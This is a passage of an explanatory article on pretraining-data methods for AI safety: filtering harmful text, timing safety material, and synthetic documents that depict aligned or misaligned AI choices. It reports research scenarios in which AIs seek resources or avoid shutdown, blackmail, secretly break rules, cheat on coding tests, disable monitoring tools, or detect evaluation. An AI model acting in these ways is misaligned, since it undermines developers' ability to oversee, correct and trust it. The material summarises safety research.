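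The filter also removed harmless text, probably including a lot of news, history and medicine, because the team's combined classifiers gave many harmless pages a score above 0. A model that has read less about crime and its victims may be worse at refusing for that reason, even if direct exposure to abuse makes no difference. The standard tests showed no broad loss of knowledge, but the models' MMLU scores were all within four points of guessing, so MMLU could hardly have detected one.

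Another reason for caution is that the effect is a five-point difference in one small model design, and a second training run might shrink the difference.

The later drops in the table are larger, but they are evidence for something slightly different. Refusal dialogues in the corpus are extra safety training, and a model that has practiced refusing for longer should be harder to get to stop refusing. Rewritten pages are a better test of exposure, since they discuss harmful subjects without modeling a refusal. Adding them lowered the rate by 10 points, to 5 points below the raw-text model, but it also restored facts that the filter had removed, so this step can't separate the two explanations either.

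### When to introduce the material

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this experiment using the same model design and datasets. All five researchers had worked on SafeLM. They trained one model with the safety material from the start, two on only safe text for the first 20% and 60% of pretraining respectively, and a fourth on only safe text throughout. The fourth was again the least safe base model.

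With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were the two that started with a period of safe text. After the mathematics training, the 20% version did best. With SafeBeam, introducing the material from the beginning worked better, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the harm tags meant. Models that got the material later also saw less of it, but the team points out that the models with the most safety material were not consistently the safest, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own.

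The study also has the closest thing to direct evidence on recognition. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' last layer to separate safe from harmful web text, and the probes did better on models that had received the safety material earlier. The improvement was slight without harm tags and much clearer with them, but the tags mark the kind of text that the probes had to identify, so the team had partly trained the models to make this distinction.

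The filter may also have removed useful facts. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the safety material from the start. Scores on most other tests were similar.

### Text about how AI systems behave

The same question comes up with text about AI. The web contains a lot of science fiction about murderous computers, as well as research papers about how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model that learns from this text how an "AI assistant" behaves might then behave the same way. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

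Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes an AI in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offers two actions. The misaligned action would give the AI something useful, such as more resources or protection from being shut down, but would go against its developers' intentions.

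The team pretrained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. One set of documents showed AI systems choosing the misaligned action in situations like those in the questions, and the other showed them choosing the aligned action. The team wrote no documents for 1,503 of the questions, which came from textbook material, to check whether any effect carried over to them.

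| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices on textbook questions, base model | Misaligned choices after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column shows results for models that, after supervised tuning and DPO, were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Like the first column of results, it covers the questions that had matching documents.

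Good examples had a far larger effect than filtering, and combining the two added little after tuning. These examples often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they teach the model about the problem as well as the right answer. They also seem to work best when they closely resemble the test. In a separate comparison, novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion had much less effect than documents about specific dilemmas.

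The third row resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan posts. The model trained with misaligned examples started worst but ended better after tuning than the model trained with ordinary data. That didn't happen when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining. Those models still made misaligned choices 42 to 43% of the time after tuning. Training on bad examples and then tuning is therefore not a dependable method, and Tice and colleagues can't fully explain why timing matters so much.

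The aligned examples also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. The low rate of misaligned choices lasted through further training on code and multiple-choice questions. But when the team trained the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned examples.

### What refusal datasets leave out

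Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples made misaligned choices more often after tuning, 13% of the time compared with 9% before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. The public safety datasets they used mostly train a model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users. They contain little about an AI agent's own high-stakes choices, such as whether to deceive its developers or acquire power.

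If that is right, these choices resemble a blind spot, except that they can occur without a harmful request. An agent might disable a monitoring tool because it gets in the way of an ordinary task, and a dataset of refused requests has no example of what to do instead. The team didn't test this explanation by adding such examples to the tuning data. Tuning on the existing datasets did lower the ordinary model's rate from 45% to 35% without the extra instruction, so refusals of harmful requests seem to carry over partly to these choices.

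### OpenAI's test on a larger scale

All of these results come from two-option questions, which are very different from watching an agent at work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned examples and another on the same amount of misaligned examples, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

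On the questions Tice and colleagues wrote, the three copies came out in the expected order, though with smaller differences and far fewer misaligned choices overall. On seven chat tests, the copies with aligned and misaligned examples usually scored about the same. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the copy with aligned examples did better, and a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, where the copy with misaligned examples did better. Both copies did at least as well as the untouched one on every chat test.

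The effect disappeared in the agent tests, which measured whether a model secretly broke rules or cheated on coding problems it couldn't solve honestly. On average, the three copies didn't differ significantly in these tests.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behavior from later training. That would explain why misaligned examples sometimes helped, and it fits the 4chan result. OpenAI also warns that such documents may make a model better at detecting when someone is testing it.

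For anyone building agents, OpenAI's result should count for more than the original, because its model was more capable and its tests were closer to real use. But it doesn't rule out the method, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues got their lowest rates after tuning by including them throughout. OpenAI also didn't test whether the documents would make ordinary safety training more effective.

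### Matching the remedy to the harm

Filtering out biology papers left models lastingly ignorant of the subject, but filtering out abuse and other harmful pages seems to have made SafeLM's refusals less durable. O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the biology experiment, speculate that the results differ because the first concerns knowledge and the second propensity. Removing the right documents can take away precise facts, but abuse and a willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on such facts, and a model may need some understanding of these behaviors to avoid them.

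To check this, the team retested two models from the SafeLM paper, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on filtered data, with 250 harmful requests. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and considerably more vulnerable to some prompt-based attacks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

The retest fits their explanation but is a fairly weak test of it, because the explanation was partly a response to the SafeLM results and the retest used models from the same experiment. The biology models were also four times as large, and their filter worked differently. A stronger test would remove hazardous facts and abusive text from the same corpus, separately and together, and measure both knowledge and conduct in every model.

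The distinction also needs some refinement, because filtering can reduce a propensity. Removing discussion of AI cut misaligned choices in the base model from 45% to 31%, and the Olmo model without 4chan data was less toxic before steering. But in both cases another approach did better in the end: aligned examples reduced misaligned choices much further, and the model with 4chan data responded better to DPO. A developer who plans to train the model further may therefore get more from good examples and some exposure to bad ones than from removal.

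Using the wrong remedy could do damage. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve the information in a harmful page while changing how it is presented. That suits the history of lynching, where people need the facts and the danger comes from the page's attitude. It would be a bad way to treat a method for making a virus more transmissible, because the facts themselves are dangerous and a classroom lecture would teach them just as well. Harm tags have the same drawback, since the model still trains on the original text.

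A single subject can need both added context and filtering. Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples of AI behavior and putting existing discussion of misalignment in context, but also filtering out selected material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A model could use those accounts to work out when someone is watching, whereas stories about rebellious computers affect what it tends to do.

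Pension fraud depends more on conduct than on specialist knowledge. Writing a persuasive letter to an elderly customer takes only ordinary writing skill, so removing every account of such scams would probably weaken a model's ability to recognize fraud more than its ability to commit it. Police warnings and victims' stories therefore belong in the corpus, but a developer has good reason to filter out details of an unpatched flaw in a pension provider's software.
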